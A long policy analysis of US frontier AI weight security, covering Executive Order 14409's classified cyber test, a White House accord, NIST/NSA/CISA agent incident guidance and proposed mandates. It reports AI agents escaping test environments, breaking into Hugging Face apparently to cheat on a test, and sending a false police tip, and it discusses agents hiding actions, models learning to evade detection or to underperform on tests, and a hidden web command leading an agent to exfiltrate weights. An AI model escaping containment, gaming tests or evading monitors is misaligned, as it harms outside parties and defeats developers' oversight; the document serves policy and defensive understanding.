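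In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about each commitment. The average for weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had done anything. Its security may still have been good, because companies may have good reasons to keep their defences secret.

### The classified test in Executive Order 14409

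Under Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, the government asks developers for early access to their models. President Trump had declined to sign a very similar draft less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned it would stifle innovation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the only substantive change was to cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

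The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework around it. A model above the test's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The process is meant to work like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered.
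2. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the head of CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The Treasury helps design the scheme but has no stated part in decisions about individual models. The order only requires the agencies to consult NIST, although NIST's AI centre already tests models by agreement with developers. Davis Wright Tremaine still expects the centre to play a meaningful role in the reviews.

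The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* describes a review 30 days before public release, but in the order the 30 days precede release to trusted partners. If a developer plans to give a model to banks on 1 October and to the public in December, the government's access can begin on 1 September. By then, the weights may have been on the developer's servers for months.

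The test measures what a model can do to other people's computers, so how well a developer guards its weights doesn't affect the result. The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection" and to limits on use and disclosure. These terms seem meant to protect the developer's model from careless or dishonest officials. The order sets no security standard for the developer's own copy, although its opening policy statement includes protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

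How much the terms matter depends on the kind of access, which the order doesn't specify. The weights stay on the developer's servers if officials only send questions to a model there, but if the NSA receives a copy, the weights could be stolen from the NSA as well. The Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors.

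Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. She proposes that research centres which the government funds but doesn't run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models first. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The second proposal seems easier to defend. Officials have a reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. There seems to be no similar reason to hide what a hospital or bank must do to qualify for early access.

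### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August 2026 that the framework was finished. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the test and its thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The official who confirmed that the framework was finished in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* did not describe its contents.

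Most of what is known about the framework's scope comes from people familiar with a closed White House meeting the next day. Officials there told American companies that the tests would not cover open-weight models, including those of their Chinese rivals, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The framework therefore applies to closed models, such as the main products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

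The exemption fits poorly with the purpose of the test. If a closed model is too good at breaking into computers, its developer can restrict access, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. The administration couldn't have forced Chinese companies to take part, but it could have invited American companies to submit their open-weight models. The Standard suggests that the government wanted to help the United States compete with China, where developers release many of their best models openly.

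National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defends the flexible approach by saying that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it went through the process. That is a good argument for rules officials can change quickly, but it doesn't explain why companies can't read the current version. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI labs were unhappy with the secrecy. A lab that never saw the draft has trouble predicting whether its next model will qualify, or what the government will expect if it does.

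The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the British and Australian AI institutes, which also test models. The agencies had to work out the security terms for early access in the framework, so those terms aren't public either.

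### What a refusal can cost

The order disclaims mandatory licensing. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that even if it hadn't, the administration would have needed a statute to create a licensing system, and the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt to do so without one. Legally, at least, a developer can therefore decline to take part.

Two think tanks with different politics doubt that it can in practice. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), on the blog of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the testing programme a de facto involuntary system of pre-approval. In August, the left-leaning Center for American Progress published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), in which Adam Conner, who also wrote the October article on the framework, argues that a series of separate steps now works like a licence. Axios'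 *AI+ Government* newsletter calls it a "shadow AI policy", made through interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

They have some evidence. Two weeks after the export letter of June 2026 forced Anthropic to shut off two models, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved the broad launch. Since February, the Pentagon has been fighting in court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", after a dispute over the terms on which it would use the company's models. A developer with government customers has to take that kind of threat seriously.

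But Anthropic's case doesn't fully fit this account. The government had reportedly helped test Fable 5 and approved its release before sending the letter, so the letter can't have been punishment for refusing tests. The case also suggests that taking part in testing may not protect a company. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and mostly objects to the secrecy and the lack of limits.

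In the public cases, officials used this pressure to control who could use a model and when. The government is not known to have required a developer to protect its weights better in any of them. A company could comply with every such request while its researchers kept copies of the weights on their laptops.

### Agents that left their test environments

In a 2024 emergency exercise with industry, CISA treated the AI system as the victim. According to SecurityWeek, the exercise covered incidents that jeopardised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of other systems and information connected with it. By the summer of 2026, AI agents in training or testing were themselves causing breaches.

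In the best-known case, in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* describes the break-in as an attempt to cheat on the test. OpenAI confirmed the break-in on 21 July and said about a week later that its models had targeted three more companies.

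Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July and a fourth later. In September, OpenAI again halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one of them escaped to the open internet.

The Mitiga executive who wrote in TechRadar says that about half of the roughly 30 disclosed cases reached an outside party. Some of the causes were mundane. In Anthropic's incidents, the test machines had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding with a partner, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Developers and victims were also slow to find out:

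- A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.
- OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after an agent had got into a government health website, an incident that led to Australia's plan for compulsory security.
- Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

To protect its weights from theft, a developer looks for suspicious incoming traffic and outgoing files. These cases show that it also has to protect outsiders from its own experiments. The danger is greatest before release, when engineers run models with reduced safeguards and deliberately give them hacking tasks. This is also before the government's 30 days of access begin. Officials who run the NSA's classified test presumably need the same precautions, because it involves similar tasks.

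### The accord of 29 September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence was partly a response to these incidents. President Trump signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both joined the 2023 commitments, were not among the signatories. The two-page text, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, has four layers:

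- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who makes a separate check
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both

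The first layer would have been relevant to the Hugging Face break-in. It is much less relevant to a spy or dishonest employee who copies the weights, because its controls are meant to monitor the model. Some measures, such as limits on outgoing connections, would hinder both an escaping agent and a thief, but a company could monitor its agents well and still leave employees able to copy the weights.

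Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither establishes a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both report a successful audit after very different checks. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might narrow the differences. They also accepted in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

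The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and set dates for the first steps, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for introducing the internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place; aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

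The companies will hire their auditors up to a month before the minimum standards exist. Until then, an auditor can learn how the company works but can't judge whether it meets the standards. The board committee may then have to review compliance with standards that are only a few days old. Its first meeting will probably reveal whether each company has set up the required bodies, but little about how well the controls work.

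### The guidance of 16 October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA have described in more detail what such controls could include. Their *Key Practices* are for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies based the practices on NIST's existing framework for handling cyber incidents and on its AI centre's experience of testing frontier models.

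The guidance centres on control incidents, in which an agent oversteps its operator's limits without instruction. The limits can be "explicit or implicit", so an agent can cause an incident by doing something nobody thought to forbid. The National Law Review gives examples that need not involve hacking, such as an agent moving machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authority. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

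The ten practices fall into five stages.

| Stage | Main advice |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Give each agent only the access its task needs, on machines used once; let it reach only approved network addresses; restrict ways of copying weights or running the model unobserved; rehearse for incidents |
| Detect | Define each agent's limits; monitor the model, its software, the machine and the network; keep logs out of its reach; plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
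| Respond | Stop the agent and pause similar ones; save the weights, logs and blocked actions needed for an investigation; cancel any passwords or keys it obtained |
| Recover | Rebuild from verified copies; replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it; record the remaining risk |
| Report | Warn affected parties; meet legal duties; voluntarily tell NIST and NSA about incidents and near-misses; inform the public where appropriate |

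The agencies tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in their controls often. Senior leaders should therefore accept the risk before a training run or test starts. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also recommend using AI systems to attack the controls in advance, but only where a system that strays from its task couldn't harm critical systems. This limit is sensible, since a cybersecurity test that went out of control led to the Hugging Face break-in.

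Investigators are to check important facts with people and with models from a different family than the agent's. If the agent hid what it was doing, a closely related model might have the same tendency and dismiss the evidence.

Recovery during training needs particular care because the developer is still changing the model. If an agent scores well by breaking into a computer and the developer keeps that result in training, the model learns to break in. If the developer penalises every break-in that the monitors detect, the model may learn to avoid detection. The agencies ask for recovery procedures that avoid both outcomes, but nobody yet has a reliable general method for this.

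Saving the weights and several intermediate versions as evidence, like keeping backups, leaves more copies to steal. The agencies advise saving only what the investigation needs. A careful developer would keep the copies in the same protected store as the working model and delete them on a fixed date.

The Mitiga executive complains that the layers listed for monitoring leave out identity, meaning the accounts and digital keys through which an agent acts in other systems. That is a fair criticism of the monitoring practice, but the guidance does call for operators to cancel credentials after an incident, and it cites a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens.

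### An agent misled by an outsider

Suppose a developer is testing a coding agent that is allowed to read public web pages. An outsider has hidden a command in one of those pages, and the agent obeys it and sends part of the model weights to the outsider's server. This is a cyber incident, because the outsider obtained secret information without authority, but not a control incident, because the agencies treat the agent as having followed instructions.

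Small changes to the story change the answer.

| What happens | Control incident? | Cyber incident? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copies the weights to an outside server on its own initiative | Yes | Yes |
| It does so because of a hidden command on a web page | No | Yes |
| It does so because a phrase triggers a planted backdoor | No | Yes |
| A hidden command tells it to read one file, and it then copies the weights unprompted | Probably, because of the second step | Yes |
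| The operator tells it to attack a practice target, which is really another company's network | Unclear | Yes |

The last row resembles Anthropic's incidents. The operator told the agent to attack something, which suggests that the action was instructed. But the operator also meant the attack to stay inside a simulation, and an implicit limit counts. The agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, which makes them more likely to count this case as one. Their decision would probably depend on whether the agent had signs that the target was real and continued anyway.

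Knowing whether an agent obeyed a hidden command or acted on its own helps the developer find the cause. If it obeyed a hidden command, engineers need to make it better at ignoring instructions in the material it reads. If it acted on its own, they have to find out why it departed from its task and whether similar agents would do the same. The developer won't know which happened when the alarm goes off, so it should stop the agent equally fast in either case and read the logs later.

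It can affect who hears about the theft. The guidance asks developers to voluntarily tell NIST and NSA about control incidents and near-misses. The theft by hidden command is neither, so a developer could comply with this request without reporting it. The guidance also tells companies to meet their legal duties to report cyber incidents, but CISA's general reporting rule has not taken effect, and the state frontier laws require developers to report a theft of weights only after somebody has been hurt. A developer could therefore lose its weights to a hidden command without having to tell any American agency.

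NIST may use the same division in its main incident guidance. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly a second for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The incident with the misled agent could belong in either part, since an attacker caused it and the agent carried it out. NIST could avoid this problem by giving both parts the same first steps and the same request to report, and leaving classification until after the investigation.

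## Whether governments should make security compulsory

The American frontier laws let each developer choose how well to protect its model weights, and the EU requires "adequate" protection without defining the word. A mandate would go further by setting a legal minimum that an inspector can check, with a penalty for falling short. The case for one rests on four claims:

1. Stolen weights would do serious harm.
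2. Developers would suffer only part of that harm, so they spend too little on preventing it.
3. Developers can't keep out the most capable states without help.
4. A mandate would improve security at an acceptable cost.

All four are open to dispute. Someone who believes that theft would be disastrous may also prefer that governments offer developers help and leave the choice to them.

### How much a thief would gain

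The Chinese government could use stolen weights to quickly adapt American models to its own purposes, according to CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises*. If a stolen model is good at finding software flaws, spies could exploit the flaws it finds before software companies have time to fix them.

The main objection to compulsory security is that freely available models soon gain abilities similar to those of the protected ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals from a think tank, puts China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier overall.

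On the British estimate, someone who stole a model on its release day would be four to seven months ahead of someone who waited for an open one. The gain is larger for unreleased models, the subject of The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. A thief who took the weights three months before release would be seven to ten months ahead, and one who could break in again for each new model would never fall behind.

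A head start of a few months could matter a great deal for a tool that can break into a power company's network, though it hardly matters for one that writes essays. The gap in a single dangerous skill can also be much larger than the overall gap. The first claim therefore seems right for the most capable models for a limited time after training, but weak for older ones.

### Distillation

A rival can get part of the same benefit without breaking in, by training its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3. In September 2026, the NSA and other agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies. The Manhattan Institute, which reports both statements, says Chinese laboratories used fraudulent accounts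 to collect the answers. Outsiders cannot easily check such accusations, because no file is stolen and a model's training data can also include another model's answers from the public web.

American developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would let them cooperate against theft and distillation, for example by warning each other about suspicious accounts, without risking a competition lawsuit. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it only to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the risks. The condition might help American models compete with Chinese ones, but it is odd as a security measure because it would give foreign rivals some of what the safe harbour is supposed to protect.

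Distillation weakens the case for a mandate because a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead to rivals who train their own models on its public model's answers. But distillation produces an imitation, which may be poor at anything the rival didn't think to ask about. The rival also needs its own chips for training and usually has to wait until the model is on sale, whereas a thief with the weights has the exact model, possibly before release. A law against distillation would need different measures from one protecting weights, such as identity checks on customers and usage limits, which would inconvenience many honest users.

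### Whether developers already have enough reason

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) reports that supporters of light regulation argue companies don't need onerous rules because they already want to avoid both Chinese domination and technical catastrophes. Companies also have trade secrets to guard, and American law gives them some further incentive because it protects trade secrets only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep them secret.

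The usual reply is that a company counts only its own losses. Suppose better security would cost a developer $200 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 5%. If a theft would cost the company $2 billion, the expected saving is too small to justify the expense:

5% × $2 billion = $100 million

If the theft would also cost everyone else $8 billion, the total saving is well above the cost:

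5% × $10 billion = $500 million

These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If the company itself stood to lose $5 billion, the better security would save it $250 million a year, and it would buy that security without any law.

How much of the harm from a stolen model falls on its developer probably depends on who steals it. A competitor can use the model to take the developer's customers, but an intelligence service that uses it for espionage takes none, so the theft that most endangers the public may cost the developer fairly little. A developer that spends heavily on security may also fall behind rivals that don't. A mandate would remove that disadvantage among companies under the same law, but not against foreign ones.

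Most of the known cases involve insiders. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that he took thousands of pages. According to prosecutors, he copied material into a notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, so a mandate that covered only model weights wouldn't have applied to them. A limit on outgoing data would have done little to stop him either, because a few thousand pages contain far less data than a model.

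In October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer who, prosecutors allege, hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. He is a permanent resident of the United States, so export rules on foreign employees would generally not have applied to him. In 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system and taken details of its technology. The company told its staff and board but not the FBI, and it reportedly kept the matter from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that considers its own losses but not those of others.

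Google had money, skilled security staff and a strong commercial reason to guard its files, but a trusted employee still stole them. Supporters of a mandate can argue that commercial reasons aren't enough, while opponents can reply that a legal duty wouldn't have stopped the employee either. The known cases can't settle this because they include only thieves who were caught, but they suggest that a useful mandate would have to cover training methods as well as weights.

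None of these cases involved a foreign state copying the weights of a closed frontier model. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risks, says he thinks it "entirely possible" that China is already doing this. He adds that such theft could give Chinese officials more extensive access to the models than the US government has.

### What developers cannot do alone

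Even a company with strong security can't threaten a foreign government with sanctions. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by foreign states as the most important priority in AI security. The paper also recommends that governments share classified intelligence about attackers, help vet staff, and invest in measures that a company can't justify commercially.

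Some of the help would be technical. Leading AI companies can depend on billions of lines of code, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the NSA and CISA to develop better methods of searching it for flaws and to share those methods with developers. IAPS suggests that the NSA offer AI developers and data centres the voluntary threat detection it already provides to its industry partners.

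Developers' inability to resist states is mostly a reason for governments to help them, since developers could accept that help without a mandate. Fining a company after a top-priority state operation wouldn't make it better able to stop the next one. Compulsion would be justified on these grounds only if companies would refuse help, perhaps because they don't want officials inside their networks or because the protective measures slow down their researchers. The law could require SL3, the level meant to stop criminals and insiders, and the government could help developers go further.

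Securing one route may also lead spies to use another. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) described hacking as one of many tools that the Communist Party uses to acquire American technology, along with buying data from vendors and intercepting it in transit. This limits what any single requirement can achieve, but better security can still help, since the other routes may be slower or yield less.

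A mandate also needs a competent inspector. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI, the government's AI centre, gets $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. On RAND's scale, a standard operation by a leading state agency has a budget of up to $10 million, so simulating one such attack could use up the centre's annual budget. Congress would have to provide enough money for inspections or rely on private auditors.

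### What compulsion would cost

RAND studied seven sets of security rules in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to see what might work for AI. It warns that overly strict requirements could limit innovation, keep out small companies and make the United States less competitive.

Slower research can be compared with the risk of theft. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China, and strict security slows American research by 10%. Over a year, that costs about 1.2 months of the lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the security pays for itself when it reduces the yearly chance of theft by more than about 17 percentage points:

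1.2 ÷ 7 = 17%

If the slowdown is only 3%, a reduction of about 5 points is enough. Nobody has published good estimates of either number. The small pilot that IAPS proposes, in which government and industry would run finished models under advanced protection, would at least measure some of the burden. It would reveal less about training, where strict security interferes more with daily work.

The burden on small companies is easier to limit, because the law can exempt them. Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that rules tied to very large training runs would affect only a few rich companies, and that compliance would be a small share of their costs. But a small company with a dangerous model is also an attractive target, so the exemption should depend on both the company's revenue and what it has trained.

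A more serious objection is that compulsory security could concentrate power. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take more control of advanced AI and accepts that the security risks are real. But he fears this could give control of the technology to intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees", and he wants security measures that spread some of the power. The Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after a contract dispute makes this fear plausible. Officials who decide whether a company's security is good enough could fail it as punishment for something else. Published standards and a right of appeal would reduce this danger but not remove it.

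Technical rules can also become outdated quickly. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work" (Fathom, 2026). He prefers competing private verifiers, whose licences the government can revoke if their work proves unreliable. This would let testing methods improve without a new law. But if developers choose their own verifier, they may choose a lenient one, and the government may discover this only after a theft. Some controls, however, stay useful for longer. Two-person approval was a sensible precaution long before AI, and a law could safely require it.

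### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence could settle several of these disputes. Researchers can measure how far open models trail closed ones, and pilot projects can measure how much strict security slows people down. Independent inspectors could check whether companies already protect their weights as well as a mandate would require. Their findings could change minds on both sides, depending on whether they kept finding weights on laptops.

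Other disagreements would remain. The calculation above counts slower American research as a drawback, but many people, including the head of Anthropic, think the whole industry should slow down and would see some of the delay as a benefit. Someone who lives outside both the United States and China may care less about which country leads and more about keeping dangerous models away from criminals. People also disagree about how far to trust the state compared with private companies, and about whether taxpayers or shareholders should pay for protection against foreign spies.

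They also differ over how to act before the evidence is in. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks prove unlikely, and that don't create an apparatus open to misuse. War on the Rocks stresses that secure data centres take years to build, while AI capabilities advance in months. On that view, a government that waits for proof of the risks won't have secure data centres ready when the proof arrives. Governments could partly satisfy both by planning secure data centres now and deciding later who must use them.

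### Required security and required review

Many proposals for "AI security" would have the government test models before release, which does little to protect the weights. If a developer finishes a model in January and officials test it in May, a spy could copy the weights in February, and officials would only learn how dangerous the stolen model is. A review before release might, however, stop a developer from selling access to a well-guarded model that helps amateurs make a virus, which good security wouldn't prevent.

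Government review of AI models can also create more copies that could be stolen. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to give the Energy Department their code, training data and model weights on request.

The two requirements also give officials different powers. A review lets them delay or block a product, whereas a security rule leaves the developer free to decide what to sell. Someone who fears government control of AI can therefore consistently oppose review and support a minimum security standard. This distinction would be less clear under Wiblin's suggestion that Congress could require companies to secure their weights against theft before training more powerful models, because a security inspector could then halt research.

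### What the current proposals would require

Most of the bills and plans below mainly cover testing, planning or reporting. The last column shows whether each would also set a minimum level of protection.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Minimum security for weights |
|---|---|---|
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Safeguards matched to hazard levels, checked by federal examiners | Yes, once agencies set the levels |
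| Belfield's phases | Security standards that tighten as models improve | Yes, eventually |
| Senate "duty of care" (under negotiation) | Proof of reasonable precautions | Depends on what "reasonable" means |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk plans, incident reports and independent verification | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Testing, safety plans and outside evaluators | Unclear |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports of dangerous incidents, including theft of weights | None apparent |
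| American AI Security Act | NSA review before release | None apparent |

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy paper from November, comes closest to a full mandate. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies would have six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires, as the government already does for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their buildings and models, and check that the safeguards protect against theft and misuse. Being on site, they could notice if managers switched off a control between annual audits. They would also be insiders whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit, so they would need careful vetting. The paper describes penalties mainly for companies that supply military and intelligence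 agencies, and it doesn't specify what would happen to a purely commercial developer with poor security.

Belfield would start with the security reports that Executive Order 14110 required and gradually turn them into stricter, written standards. He mentions RAND's security levels as an example and expects companies to need help from intelligence agencies at SL4 and SL5. He treats approval of training runs and releases as separate steps. If a company refused to take part, governments would enforce the system by denying it the large numbers of advanced chips it needs. The threat is strong, but a company that already has its chips could ignore it for a while.

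The president could also act without a new law. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the security of frontier developers is a national security responsibility and shouldn't be left to private business decisions. Such measures could be short-lived, because a later president could revoke them, as happened with Executive Order 14110.

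Despite its name, the American AI Security Act is mainly about reviewing AI models before release. Representative Josh Gottheimer announced the bill in September 2026 and introduced it with Mike Lawler on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, to test whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline. The bill would make compulsory much of what Executive Order 14409 invites developers to do voluntarily.

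The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, grew out of a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that required developers to publish their security procedures, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Fathom says the bill holds developers and their verifiers to one public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". That could make it stronger than the Illinois law, whose auditors only check whether a company follows its own framework. Its protection of model weights would depend on whether verifiers treat theft as part of that risk. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one congressman asked for the bill to include language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan's office says the bill would put the matters covered by the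 California, New York and Illinois frontier laws under federal control, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

Those state laws require a company to report stolen weights only after someone has been hurt. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would close that gap by requiring developers of the most capable models to tell the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering a theft, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Seven days is slow if the police still have a chance of recovering a drive, but much better than no report.

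If Anthropic's draft follows the company's earlier framework, it would cover developers of very large models who have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. The spending test would cover a rich start-up with no sales, which the state laws miss. However, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only for a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, so the government couldn't block a model just because its weights were poorly protected.

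Senate negotiators have discussed letting the Commerce Secretary send in government auditors and demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable". It also says that President Trump considers existing powers sufficient, which suggests he wouldn't sign a new law.

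The Democrats won both houses in November and will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Ending debate in the Senate takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes 67 in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a mandate, overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks measures that both parties already like, such as stopping the theft of weights, could win that many. Congress could also put a security requirement into a bill that the president needs, as it did in December 2025 when it added section 1513 to the annual defence act.
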